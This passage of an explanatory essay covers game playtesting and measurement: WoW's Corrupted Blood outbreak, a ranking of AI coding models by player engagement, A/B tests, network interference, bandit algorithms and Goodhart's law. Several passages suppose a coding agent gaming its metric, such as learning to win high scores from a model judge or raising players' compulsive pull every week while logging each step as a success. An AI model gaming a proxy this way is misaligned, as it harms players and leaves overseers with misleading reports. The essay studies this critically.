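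Magic's designers drew slightly different lessons. In *The Nadu Situation*, the game's head designer argues that there will always be a last day for changes, and that moving it earlier would not solve the problem. But changes could stop before testing does, so somebody could have played with the new Nadu. Wizards would also have needed a safe version to fall back on if those tests had gone badly. Majors proposes something close to this. He wants every group to comment while the testers are still at work, and says he should default to something he understands better when he cannot judge a card's effects.

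### A disease that left its dungeon

In September 2005, Blizzard added a dungeon to World of Warcraft, its online role-playing game. The dungeon's final monster, Hakkar, could infect players with a contagious disease called Corrupted Blood. According to Meyer's *20 years ago*, it drained 200 health points every two seconds. The disease was supposed to stay in the dungeon, but engineers explain in PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague* that the designers forgot to remove it from pets, the creatures that accompany some characters. If a player dismissed an infected pet during the fight, the game saved the pet with the disease. When the player summoned it again in a crowded city, everyone nearby could catch the disease.

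The engineers describe months of preparation but don't mention a test in which somebody took an infected pet to a city. A tester who stayed in the dungeon would have seen the disease work as intended. If few groups left with an infected pet, a small test would probably have missed the fault. After release, a single infected pet was enough to start an outbreak because the disease was contagious.

Blizzard noticed almost immediately but took days to find the cause. A count of deaths would have shown that something was wrong in the cities, but tracing the problem to pets would have required logging the source of each infection. Few developers would think to do that for a disease they expected to stay in one room. Meanwhile, some players deliberately carried the disease from city to city, and others warned their friends to stay in the countryside.

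The repair was difficult because the game had already saved infected pets on many servers. Blizzard could either search every pet in the world or check each one when its owner summoned it. After several partial repairs, and nearly a month after the outbreak began, it solved the problem by making pets unable to catch the disease. A developer that publishes a new version overnight can still have this problem, because restoring the old code does not undo what the faulty code has saved.

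The same engineers describe a failure in 2006 that involved no bug in the rules. To open the gates of Ahn'Qiraj, an ancient city, the players on each server had to gather huge quantities of supplies and then wait five days. The engineers foresaw that this would bring everyone on the server to one place at once, but Blizzard had not expected people from across North America to create new characters on Medivh, the first server to finish, just to watch. About 4,000 characters gathered there, far more than the game could display properly. Blizzard decided never to run such an event again and looked for ways to spread the excitement across more places. A test with a few hundred people could have measured how the software handled a crowd, but not how many outsiders would come.

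These accounts come from interviews given more than ten years after the events, so small details may be unreliable. The main facts are unflattering to Blizzard, which makes them easier to believe.

### Ranking AI models by what players do

Playgama has used telemetry to compare the AI models that build games. Its AI Game Index covers 4,200 games that people published between 22 September and 21 October 2026 on Sandbox, its section for AI-made games. *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents* (Feld, 2026) reports the results for eight models. A "play" is a session of at least 30 seconds.

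| Model | Share of new games | Median likes per 1,000 plays | Median time per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 3.8% | 65 | 4 min 58 s |
| Sol | 11% | 58 | 4 min 30 s |
| Claude Sonnet | 8% | 58 | 3 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek | 1.6% | 42 | 4 min 32 s |
| Gemini Pro | 1.9% | 40 | 4 min 25 s |
| Claude Opus | 54% | 39 | 4 min 30 s |
| Claude Fable | 3% | 30 | 3 min 45 s |
| Gemini Flash | 1.8% | 30 | 3 min 28 s |

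Playgama says that the index measures whether anyone wants to play what a model builds, which benchmarks cannot measure. The index has an advantage over most of the evidence on AI-made games, because the players chose to come and could leave whenever they liked. But likes and playing time may not measure a game's value, and even if they do, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better at making games.

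The 30-second rule can favor games that people quit early, because it doesn't count those plays. Suppose 1,000 people open each of two games. In the first, 700 leave within 30 seconds and 20 of the remaining 300 press "like", which gives 67 likes per 1,000 counted plays. In the second, 900 stay and 40 press "like", which gives 44. The first game scores higher, even though most people left and it earned half as many likes. Median playing time has the same weakness, because it also leaves out the people who disliked a game most quickly.

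Some of the samples are also small. If the shares apply to all 4,200 games, Opus built about 2,270 of them, Astra 160 and DeepSeek 67. Audiences are very uneven. On one version of Playgama's list of top games, the first had 985 plays, the tenth 301 and the thirtieth 76. A game with 20 plays can only score a multiple of 50, so a median that includes many such games depends heavily on the minimum number of plays for a game to count. The differences between DeepSeek, Gemini Pro and Opus could easily be due to chance.

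The main problem is that people chose their own models, and larger samples would not fix that. Opus built more than half of the games, so its users probably include many who picked the most popular model for a first attempt. Playgama notes that plenty of agent-built games come from people "who have never written a line of code". The few who chose Astra may have had more experience, more money to spend on revisions or a better idea.

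The software used to make a game may also affect how many likes it gets. The median game made with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, earned 65 likes per 1,000 plays. Astra's median was also 65, but Sol, another OpenAI model, built about three times as many games as Astra and had a median of 58. One possible explanation is that Sol's games do better when people make them in Codex. The difference would then be partly due to the tool or to the kind of person who uses it.

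Genre alone could produce the gap between Astra and Opus. Suppose relaxing games receive 80 likes per 1,000 plays and racing games receive 30, whichever model builds them. A model whose games are 70% relaxing and 30% racing would average 65 likes, while one whose games are 18% relaxing and 82% racing would average 39. The first would appear far ahead even though both were equally good at each genre. The mix of genres on the platform also changes with its promotions. Three days before the index period began, *Everyone’s waiting for an open-world game. How about making yours?* (Ilicheva, 2026) invited people to spend a week building open-world games with AI. The prize was publication on Playgama's main site.

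Games also reach different players. Kachmar says that new games start to get visitors soon after publication, and that Playgama recommends a game more widely if people stay and return. But the company's instructions tell agents that a Sandbox game "doesn't get players on its own" and offer a "boost" to bring some. Dividing likes by plays corrects for the size of an audience but not for who is in it. A maker who sends the link to twenty friends will probably get more likes per play than one whose players come from a recommendation list.

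The index has a single entry for Claude Opus. Smith reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so that entry may include games made with older versions. Astra was new that month and had no older versions. Opus's share of new games also rose to 62% in the latest week of the period, while Sol's fell to 8%, so the people making games with each model may have changed even when the model did not.

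Playgama also has an interest in the result. It shows advertisements from a game's first session, so it benefits when people play for longer, and a ranking of famous models brings its platform publicity. There is no sign that it altered the figures, but it chose which behaviour to measure, how long a play must last to count and how to group the models. Each of these choices could change the ranking.

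### How the index compares with a benchmark

Movie2Game-Bench had models turn films into browser games. It included the four OpenAI and Anthropic model families that built most of the games on the Sandbox and the most liked ones. Xie and colleagues gave every model the same 22 films and instructions, which removes differences in genre and in makers' ideas. Their overall score is weighted 40% on general quality, 40% on how well the game uses its film, and 20% on ratings from model players.

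| Model | Likes per 1,000 plays on Playgama | Benchmark: overall | Benchmark: use of the film | Benchmark: model players' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 65 | 55.4 | 26.9 | 59.0 |
| Sol | 58 | 55.2 | 32.7 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 58 | 42.6 | 30.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus | 39 | 46.4 | 33.4 | 49.8 |

Astra leads both rankings, but with only four models, two unrelated rankings would share a leader a quarter of the time. Astra also leads Sol by only a tiny margin on the benchmark and ranks last of the four at using the film, so a benchmark that gave more weight to the films would have a different winner.

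Sonnet's games attract more likes than Opus's on Playgama, while Opus scores higher on the benchmark. But people spent longer on Opus's games, a median of 4 minutes 30 seconds compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds on Sonnet's. Ranking the four models by playing time gives an order compatible with the benchmark's, with Opus and Sol tied. Playgama's data therefore conflict with the model judges' ranking of Opus and Sonnet on likes but not on playing time.

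The two projects also tested different kinds of work. On the benchmark, each agent worked alone for up to three hours, and a failed attempt scored zero. On the Sandbox, people could guide the agent, revise a game after seeing how others played it, or abandon it before anyone else saw it. A model that fails often but sometimes makes something delightful would do badly on the benchmark but could do well in the index. The benchmark used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the index may include older versions of both. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, so both rankings compare combinations of a model and a tool.

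The blind votes that Bai and colleagues collected are better evidence for Astra, because voters compared games built from identical specifications. For the other models, Playgama could learn more from its existing records. Some makers have probably published games in the same genre made with two different models. Comparing those games would remove much of the difference in makers' skill and taste, although makers have usually had more practice by the time they use the second model.

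## Randomised experiments on live players

An A/B test assigns each new player one of two versions of the game at random and shows that player the same version on every later visit. Patient players, bored children and owners of old phones therefore appear in both groups in nearly equal proportions, as do people who differ in ways nobody recorded. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions caused it.

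Suppose a game's logs show that players who open an optional tutorial return twice as often as those who skip it. The tutorial may help, or patient people may be more likely both to open it and to come back. Removing the tutorial for a random half of new players would separate these explanations, whereas more data from the same logs would not. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) describes uses for such experiments throughout a game's life, from testing an early concept to testing changes in a live game.

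### How many players a retention test needs

Suppose 19% of new players return to a game, and its designer wants to know whether a change has lowered this to 18%. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two return rates, the number of players for each version is

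$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.1539+0.1476)}{0.01^2}\approx 23{,}600.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The whole test needs about 47,200 players, so a game that gains 1,000 new players a day would take 47 days to recruit them, plus the time the last ones need to return. Detecting a fall from 19% to 14% would take only about 860 players per version. Small games can therefore use A/B tests to detect large falls like this one, but not to choose between two decent designs.

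### Coins that players could have ignored

Designers often add optional goals, such as coins to collect, assuming that players who dislike them will ignore them. Andersen, Liu and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *On the Harmfulness of Secondary Game Objectives*, using about 27,000 new players of two free browser games they had made. In Refraction, players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. In Hello Worlds, players steer a character who runs and jumps through several worlds at once. Each player received a version with no coins, coins along the natural route through a level, or coins off that route.

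| Game | Coins | Players | Median levels completed | Median playing time | Players who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refraction | None | 7,844 | 20 | 19 min 30 s | 19.5% |
| Refraction | Off the route | 8,034 | 17 | 19 min | 19.0% |
| Refraction | On the route | 7,878 | 20 | 20 min 30 s | 21.0% |
| Hello Worlds | None | 1,003 | 7 | 8 min | 20.4% |
| Hello Worlds | Off the route | 947 | 4 | 6 min | 18.4% |
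| Hello Worlds | On the route | 1,007 | 7 | 8 min 32 s | 23.2% |

Coins off the route reduced progress in both games. In Refraction, the median number of levels fell by 15% but median playing time fell by only 3%, so players probably lost much of that progress because they spent time chasing coins. The effect on playing time also varied between players, which the medians don't show. About half of Refraction's players left within 15 minutes whichever version they had. The next 40% left up to ten minutes earlier if there were coins off the route, while the most persistent 10% stayed longer. Designers tend to be keen players themselves, so they may have more in common with that 10%.

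Moving the coins onto the route reversed the harm. A reviewer looking at a screenshot of either version would see coins and might well approve.

Even a large sample can be too small to show whether a design change affects retention. In Refraction, the return rates without coins and with coins off the route differ by about half a percentage point. (The paper reports the second rate as both 19.01% and 19.24%, but its test statistic fits 19.01%.) The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.8, so data from almost 16,000 players were not enough to tell whether these coins discouraged people from returning.

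### One tutorial principle, three games

A year later, many of the same researchers tested tutorials with about 45,300 new players of Refraction, Hello Worlds and Foldit, a much more complicated game in which players fold models of proteins (Andersen, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of Tutorials on Games of Varying Complexity*). The researchers made eight versions of each game. Some explained each idea when the player first needed it, some opened with a manual, and some blocked all progress until the player had tried a new tool. Half the versions had a help button, including one with no other instructions.

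The researchers expected tutorials to keep people playing. They also expected forced practice and a help button to be useful, and timely tips to work better than a manual. The table gives median playing times for three of the versions.

| Game | No instructions | Tips when needed | Help button only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foldit | 8 min 30 s | 11 min | 9 min 30 s |
| Refraction | 17 min 30 s | 16 min 30 s | 15 min |
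| Hello Worlds | 12 min | 12 min 30 s | 12 min 34 s |

In Foldit, timely tips lengthened play by 29%, raised the median number of levels completed from 4 to 7, and worked better than the manual. In the other two games, Refraction and Hello Worlds, tutorials had no reliable effect on playing time or progress, and in Hello Worlds the tips lowered the return rate from 21.6% to 18.0%. Forced practice did not clearly help in any of the games. The help button seemed to drive people away from Refraction, although only 31% of players who had it clicked it.

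A reviewer who recommended a tutorial for Hello Worlds because tutorials had helped in Foldit would have given bad advice. Andersen and colleagues suggest that complexity may explain the difference between the games, but they also note that Foldit's players had to download the game and may have been more patient. Players were randomly assigned to a version of each game but chose the game themselves, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

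### Easier than the theory recommends

Many design guides advise making a game moderately difficult, on the theory that players lose interest if it is too hard or too easy. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, looked for the best level of difficulty in Battleship Numberline, a browser game for schoolchildren. In one mode, the game gives a number, such as 20, and the player clicks where it belongs on a line from 0 to 100 to hit a hidden submarine. Larger submarines are easier to hit.

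In the first experiment, of 10,478 sessions, moving from the smallest to the largest targets raised the success rate from 29% to 63%. Players also made 17.0 attempts on average instead of 12.6, and stayed for 72 seconds instead of 61. Since even the easiest version might have been too hard, the researchers ran a second experiment with 69,642 sessions and targets that covered up to 40% of the line. People still played longest with the largest targets, which the researchers had expected to be trivially easy.

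The second experiment varied five features at once: the type and size of target, the time limit, the set of numbers and their order. These features made 14,400 possible combinations, with about five sessions for each. Five sessions are too few to judge a single combination, but the analyst can average over the other four features and compare nine target sizes with roughly 7,700 sessions each. The same method works for every feature. For example, a set of 45 fractions kept players longer than a set of six that was about equally hard, so variety also affected how long people played.

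An earlier study of online chess, which Lomas and colleagues discuss, found that people enjoyed games most when they had about a 20% chance of winning. The two results can both be right, because the chess players chose their opponents, knew their ratings and reported their enjoyment afterwards, whereas the number-line experiment assigned the difficulty and measured how long people stayed. The experiment still shows that the usual advice fails for at least one game if the aim is longer play. Players with larger targets also improved more slowly, which is a poor result for an educational game.

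The experiment's sample was smaller than it looks because several sessions could come from the same child, which makes the usual margins of error too narrow. The software also chose a version for each session, so a child who quit and started again could get a different one.

The coin experiment contradicted common design advice, and the other two contradicted predictions by the people running them, who had studied the research on players. The features tested were all visible on screen, so these results are direct evidence that expert inspection can miss how players will respond. They don't show how often this happens, since surprising results are easier to publish. The evidence is also limited to small, free games, and most of the players were new to them.

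### Short tests and false winners

Even a large test can end before the important effects appear. The tutorial experiment gathered its Hello Worlds data in two days. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes a longer test in the shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. For half of its North American players, the company loosened the rule that places people of similar skill in the same match. After a month, the share of players returning within 14 days had fallen in nine of ten skill groups and risen among the most skilled tenth.

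Activision predicts that the damage would grow. As the weakest players left, average players would become the new weakest and leave too, until even the best had nobody easy to beat. This is plausible, but the test lasted only long enough to observe the first step. Some companies use early behaviour to predict long-term results, but they need evidence that those predictions are accurate.

Novelty can make a bad change look good. Existing players may try a new mode because it is new, adding 10% to playing time in the first week and nothing by the fourth. The results of a one-week test would support keeping the mode. The Refraction and Foldit experiments avoided this problem by admitting only new players, to whom every version was equally unfamiliar. But this meant they could not show how regular players would react to a change. To measure that, a developer can track the effect by the number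 of days since each player first saw the new version, and wait until it settles.

Running many significance tests produces some false positives. The tutorial paper reports 54 tests, and 15 have p-values below 0.05. If tutorials made no difference, chance would produce about 2.7 such results, so some of the effects are real. A strict correction requires a p-value below about 0.0009, and five results pass it. Four are benefits in Foldit, and the fifth is the fall in Hello Worlds' return rate with timely tips. The harm from Refraction's help button does not pass, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.013, so a designer should repeat that test before removing a help button.

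A coding agent that tests changes every night could run into this problem. Suppose it tests 300 changes in a year and none has any effect. At the 5% level, about 15 will look significant, and about half of those will look like improvements. If the agent keeps them, it will record seven or eight successes that are due to chance. Checking a test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes this worse. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Repeating each apparent success with new players would remove most of the false ones, but each repeat needs another full sample.

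### When players in different versions meet

All the calculations so far assume that one player's version does not affect other players. Statisticians call such effects interference. The assumption is reasonable for Refraction, which people play alone. In Call of Duty, however, friends from different test groups can join the same party, and Activision acknowledges that this can mix the groups.

Interference makes changes to balance especially hard to test. Suppose a developer gives a new card to half the players, chosen at random, and a deck with the card beats a deck without it 60% of the time. If games are even when both players or neither have the card, players with it win 55% of their games and players without it win 45%, a difference of 10 percentage points. But once everyone has the card, the average player wins 50% again. If winning makes people return, retention will also be higher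 among players with the card during the test, but it won't rise when everyone gets the card. The test could also miss harm, such as boredom when every deck contains the same card.

Players also carry effects from one group to the other by trading items, posting strategies or bringing friends into a match. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Amidst Dynamic Network Interference in Online Gaming Experiments*, analysed a two-week test in a team game from the Chinese company Tencent. The software assigned 20% of players to a new feature and another 20% to a control group. If a team included any player from the first group, the whole team got the feature. If the game formed teams of five at random, a control player would have a 41% chance of avoiding the feature in one match ($0.8^4$) and a 7% chance of avoiding it in three matches.

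Only 7.8% of the 58,565 players in the data had never encountered the feature. The estimated effect on engagement depended heavily on how the analyst handled the rest.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Compare the full groups and ignore the mixing | 0.96 |
| Drop control players who had used the feature | 5.27 |
| Adjust for exposure and players' earlier behaviour | 2.11 |

The simple comparison underestimates the feature's effect because most of the control group had used it. Dropping those players makes the estimate too high, because the remaining players had mostly avoided the feature by playing very little. The adjusted figure is more credible, but it relies on an assumption that random assignment was supposed to make unnecessary, namely that the recorded traits capture every important difference between players who met the feature often and those who met it rarely.

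Sometimes the best choice depends on how many of a player's friends also receive a change. In *Fill-Distance-Guided Active Learning for Causal Function Recovery under Network Interference*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied which of 33,523 players in 97 separate friendship networks received an undisclosed feature in an online game, then measured playing time that day. Compared with a network where nobody had the feature, the estimated gain for a player who had it peaked at about 4.0 minutes when 69% of their friends had it too, and fell to 1.8 minutes when all of them did. An analysis that ignored friends would have favoured giving the feature to everyone. The 69% figure is imprecise because it comes from a curve fitted to a single day's play. A developer also cannot arrange for every player to have exactly that share of friends with the feature.

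### Randomising whole servers or whole weeks

The usual remedy is to assign groups of people who play together, so that most encounters happen within one version. A game with separate servers can assign each server at random. This costs precision, because players on one server share events, rivals and habits. If each server has $m$ players, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between servers, the required number of players grows by a factor of

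$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If the retention test that needed 23,600 players per version runs on servers with 5,000 players each, and only 1% of the variation lies between servers, the factor is 51. The test then needs about 1.2 million players on 241 servers for each version. At 0.1%, it needs 29 servers per version. Adding players to existing servers hardly helps, because with $\rho$ at 1%, even an enormous server provides no more information than 100 independent players.

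A developer without separate servers could randomly split players into two pools, one for each version, and match them only within their own pool. But each pool would develop its own metagame, perhaps because of one influential player, so the test would provide only one observation of the metagame under each version, however many people play. Players would also share discoveries between the pools through videos and forums.

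Social networks offer another way to form groups. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta used software to find communities in its social graph and then randomised them. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) looks for groups of similar size that have few links between them and stay stable over time, then uses a statistical adjustment to recover some of the lost precision. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) focuses on people in the interior of a group, whose contacts all have the same version. These people may be less sociable than those with contacts in other groups, so an analyst has to check that they represent everyone else.

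These methods work better for lasting friendships than for matches between strangers. Zhu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to isolate players completely in a game that forms new teams for every match, because isolation would change the experience being tested. Analysts can instead correct for interference afterwards, but *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) notes that methods that remove the bias either lose a lot of precision or require a correct model of how people affect each other. According to the paper, finding a method with low bias, high precision and few assumptions is an open problem.

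A switchback test avoids mixed matches by having everyone play one version for a period and then another, in random order. The number of periods limits the test's precision. If the return rate naturally varies by about one percentage point from week to week, detecting a one-point fall would take at least 16 weeks of each version, or 32 in all, even with a million players.

Shorter periods would give more observations, but a metagame takes time to settle. Players who learn a strong deck in one week will remember it in the next, and a developer can't easily take back cards that people have bought. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) addresses the related problem that the way people affect each other can change during a test. A new card may matter little until players find the right deck for it, so its effect in the first week could differ greatly from its effect in the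 sixth.

For most balance changes, designers must therefore choose between measuring the effect they care about and getting a precise estimate. A switchback or a test across servers can still detect a large effect, such as a one-fifth drop in matches caused by a card. For small adjustments, designers will usually have to compare telemetry from before and after the change and check the result against what they predicted.

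### Letting software choose the experiments

Liu, Mandel and colleagues built a system that ran experiments on players of an online game about fractions and number lines. It explored different settings, generated hypotheses about their effects and decided what to test next, without a researcher planning each comparison.

The method in the 2026 friendship study also plans its own experiments. After each one, it identifies combinations of a player's version and their friends' versions that have little data, then picks a network and an assignment of versions that will provide more. In simulations, after seven networks, a version of the method much like the one used in the game had about one thirty-fourth of the squared error of random choices. Such a large reduction is useful when each experiment occupies a whole community of players, but it may not carry over to real players, because the researchers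 decide how people influence each other in a simulation.

Both methods still require someone to choose an outcome. Liu and colleagues' system can optimise for any objective its users specify, so it could search for longer playing time as readily as for faster learning. In Battleship Numberline, those two goals favoured different target sizes.

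## Engagement as a measure of quality

Software that plans its own experiments needs a number to maximise. In a live game, the easiest to supply is engagement, meaning behavioural measures of use such as session length, return visits and likes. Playgama's AI Game Index already ranks AI models by engagement. Engagement has well-known faults as a measure of quality, but it also has strengths that any replacement would have to match.

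Games already collect engagement data through telemetry, so using it to measure quality takes little extra work, and a popular game yields thousands of observations a day. The data also show how people play when no evaluator is present. A playtester may praise a dull level out of politeness, and a model judge may give a high score to a long list of features, but a bored player at home just closes the game. A coding agent that has learned to get high scores from the judge can't use the same methods to keep that player.

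Engagement data have also corrected experts. In the experiments with optional coins, players' progress clearly showed that the coins did harm, although nothing on the screen suggested it. Low engagement is especially informative. If most people leave within a minute, there is a problem the developer would want to know about, whether with the game, its loading time or the audience it reached. High engagement is harder to interpret because a game can hold people for reasons they would not endorse.

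### Selecting the best of many versions

Engagement is most reliable as a measure of quality when nobody has been trying to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something, a principle now called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from work by Manheim and Garrabrant.

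Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing the highest score partly selects for whatever else affects the score, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. In the extremal form, the relationship between proxy and goal holds among ordinary versions of a game but not among unusual ones. In the causal form, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, people who enjoy a game may open it every day, but sending them a daily reminder will not make them enjoy it more. In the adversarial form, somebody who knows about the proxy exploits it.

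A small calculation shows how much the regressional form costs. Let a version's engagement score be

$$P = V + U,$$

where $V$ is its value to players and $U$ is everything else that affects engagement, such as a striking thumbnail. Suppose that $V$ and $U$ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A coding agent makes 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

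The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of $P$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner scores about $2.5 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$. Since $V$ and $U$ vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average:

$$E[V \mid P] = \frac{P}{2} \approx 1.8.$$

The score therefore overstates the winner's value by a factor of two. Selection was still worthwhile, because a version picked at random would have an average value of 0 and a perfect judge of value would have achieved only 2.5. Searching through more versions also helps, since the highest-scoring of 10,000 versions scores about 5.4 and has a value of about 2.7. If this were the only problem, a supervisor could discount the scores and keep using them to select versions.

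*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives a similar result for language models. Developers often train these models to score well with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts what people would approve of. The paper compares this proxy with a "gold" reward that represents the true goal. If value is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or very small, the gold reward must keep rising with the proxy. It did not always do so in the paper's experiments, so either the noise had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law applied.

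The shape of the noise matters because a few versions may have enormous values of $U$, for instance if an agent happens to find a trick that makes people tap the screen for hours. The table compares normal noise with a heavy-tailed distribution of the same variance (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), in which such extremes are much more common.

| Engagement score | Average value with normal noise | Average value with heavy-tailed noise |
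|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 3, the two cases look the same. A score of 10 indicates an exceptional game in the normal case, but in the heavy-tailed case it almost certainly comes from a trick, because value is rarely that high. Searching through more versions would find higher scores and, eventually, worse games. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion more generally. With normal noise, the correlation between the proxy and the goal weakens very slowly as the proxy rises, but with a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution, it can turn negative. The paper adds that algorithms that can change their own environment, such as recommendation systems, may create heavy tails through feedback loops.

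So far $U$ has been harmless. Suppose instead that it consists of pressure to keep playing, and that each unit of pressure reduces a version's value by $c$. The version's true value is then $V - cU$, and with normal distributions its average at a given score is

$$\frac{(1-c)P}{2}.$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 versions has a value of about 0.9. If $c$ is 1, choosing by engagement is no better than choosing at random. If $c$ is 2, the highest-scoring of 100 versions has a value of about −1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worse, at −2.7.

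The harm can also depend on a version's underlying quality. In one case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the best options have small gaps between proxy and goal, while very large gaps occur mainly among the worst. Maximising the proxy then minimises the goal, and a lighter tail makes the decline faster. Something similar could happen with games if designers rely most on tricks when the underlying game is weak. A supervisor cannot tell from engagement data alone which of these cases applies, and needs a separate measure of value for the highest-scoring versions.

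### Playing longer than one wants to

A developer can cause this kind of harm without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but assumes that people consume what they want. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to conclude that the guest loved it.

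Their model divides each person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 plans ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. The researchers had posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be one round of a game that immediately offers another round.

Each round appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, in which case the player starts the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each round, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$, and once it has had enough, further rounds have no value to it. Let $\bar{v}$ be the average value of a round that system 2 wants, and $W$ the value of whatever else the player could have done in the same time.

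The player wants $1/(1-q)$ rounds on average. After that, system 1 adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ unwanted rounds before the player manages to leave. The net value of a session is therefore

$$\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose $\bar{v}$ is 2 and $W$ is 1, so a wanted round is worth twice the alternative.

| Version | $q$ | $p$ | Wanted rounds | Unwanted rounds | Session length | Net value |
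|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Richer game | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Some pull | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

The richer game and the version with a strong pull to keep playing have almost equal session lengths, but the richer game is worth twenty times as much to the player. An A/B test measuring session length would show a large improvement over the original for either version.

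If $p$ rises slightly, to 0.91, the net value falls below zero. System 2 foresees this and stops opening the game. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. A coding agent that raised $p$ a little every week would record a success each time until these players left. Real players would reach that point at different times, so engagement would fall more gradually. Some would never reach it, because the model assumes that people predict their own weakness accurately. A player who always expects to stop after ten rounds would keep coming back at a loss, and that loss would never show up in the engagement data.

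Treating system 2 as the real person is open to dispute, because somebody who planned to play one round and happily played five may have had a better evening than the one they planned. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that appealing to impulse does not always make people worse off, and that removing every tempting item would be a mistake. They claim only that records of what people consumed cannot distinguish what appeals to impulse from what people value on reflection, and that even a small amount of other data can help.

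### When software picks the version

An agent can find either kind of long session quickly by using a multi-armed bandit algorithm. An A/B test usually keeps the same share of players in each version until it ends, whereas a bandit keeps adjusting the shares. It sends more new players to the versions that have done best so far and a few to the others in case their poor results were bad luck.

*Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that compared bandit algorithms with random assignment for choosing among game designs. The bandits quickly explored the designs and selected the best by the chosen metric, without a person analysing the results. They also exposed fewer players to designs that performed badly, which matters in education because a poor design can waste a child's lesson. But the researchers concluded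 that people must be involved to make sure such a system optimises the right metric.

In the earlier number-line experiments by Lomas and colleagues, the largest targets kept children playing longest but slowed their improvement. A bandit algorithm rewarded for playing time would have moved nearly everybody to those targets, and the steadily longer sessions would have looked like progress. The algorithm would have worked correctly with either reward, but it would have favoured smaller targets if rewarded for improvement.

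A bandit also makes it harder to discover afterwards that the metric was wrong. Suppose 9,000 children play a game with nine versions. Random assignment gives each version about 1,000 players. A bandit might give 8,000 to the version with the longest sessions and 125 to each of the others. If a teacher then asks which version taught the most, the margins of error for those eight versions are nearly three times as wide as under random assignment. One of the eight may have been the best for learning, but the bandit assigned it few players because children left a little sooner.

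### Playing time and well-being

Studies that use logged playing time provide little evidence that games are bad for people, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from the idea that long sessions may be worth little to players.

*Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) matched playing records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo with survey answers from players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and Animal Crossing: New Horizons. Earlier research had mostly asked people to estimate their own hours. People who played more reported slightly better moods, but people may also play more when they feel well, so this does not show that the games improved anyone's mood.

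A larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), linked six weeks of play records for 38,935 players, from seven publishers, with three rounds of questions about their well-being. Repeated answers help researchers examine whether changes in playing time come before or after changes in well-being. The study found little to no evidence of a causal effect in either direction, though players' reasons for playing did seem to matter. This result is an average, so it could hide a small group whom games harm and another whom they help.

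Neither study assigned playing time at random. During a console shortage in Japan, however, shops sold some consoles by lottery, so chance decided which applicants could buy one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used these lotteries as a natural experiment and found that games improved well-being. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the logs provide. But it concerns access to a console during a pandemic, when people had fewer alternatives, and it does not compare a game that holds players for one hour with a version of the same game that holds them for two.

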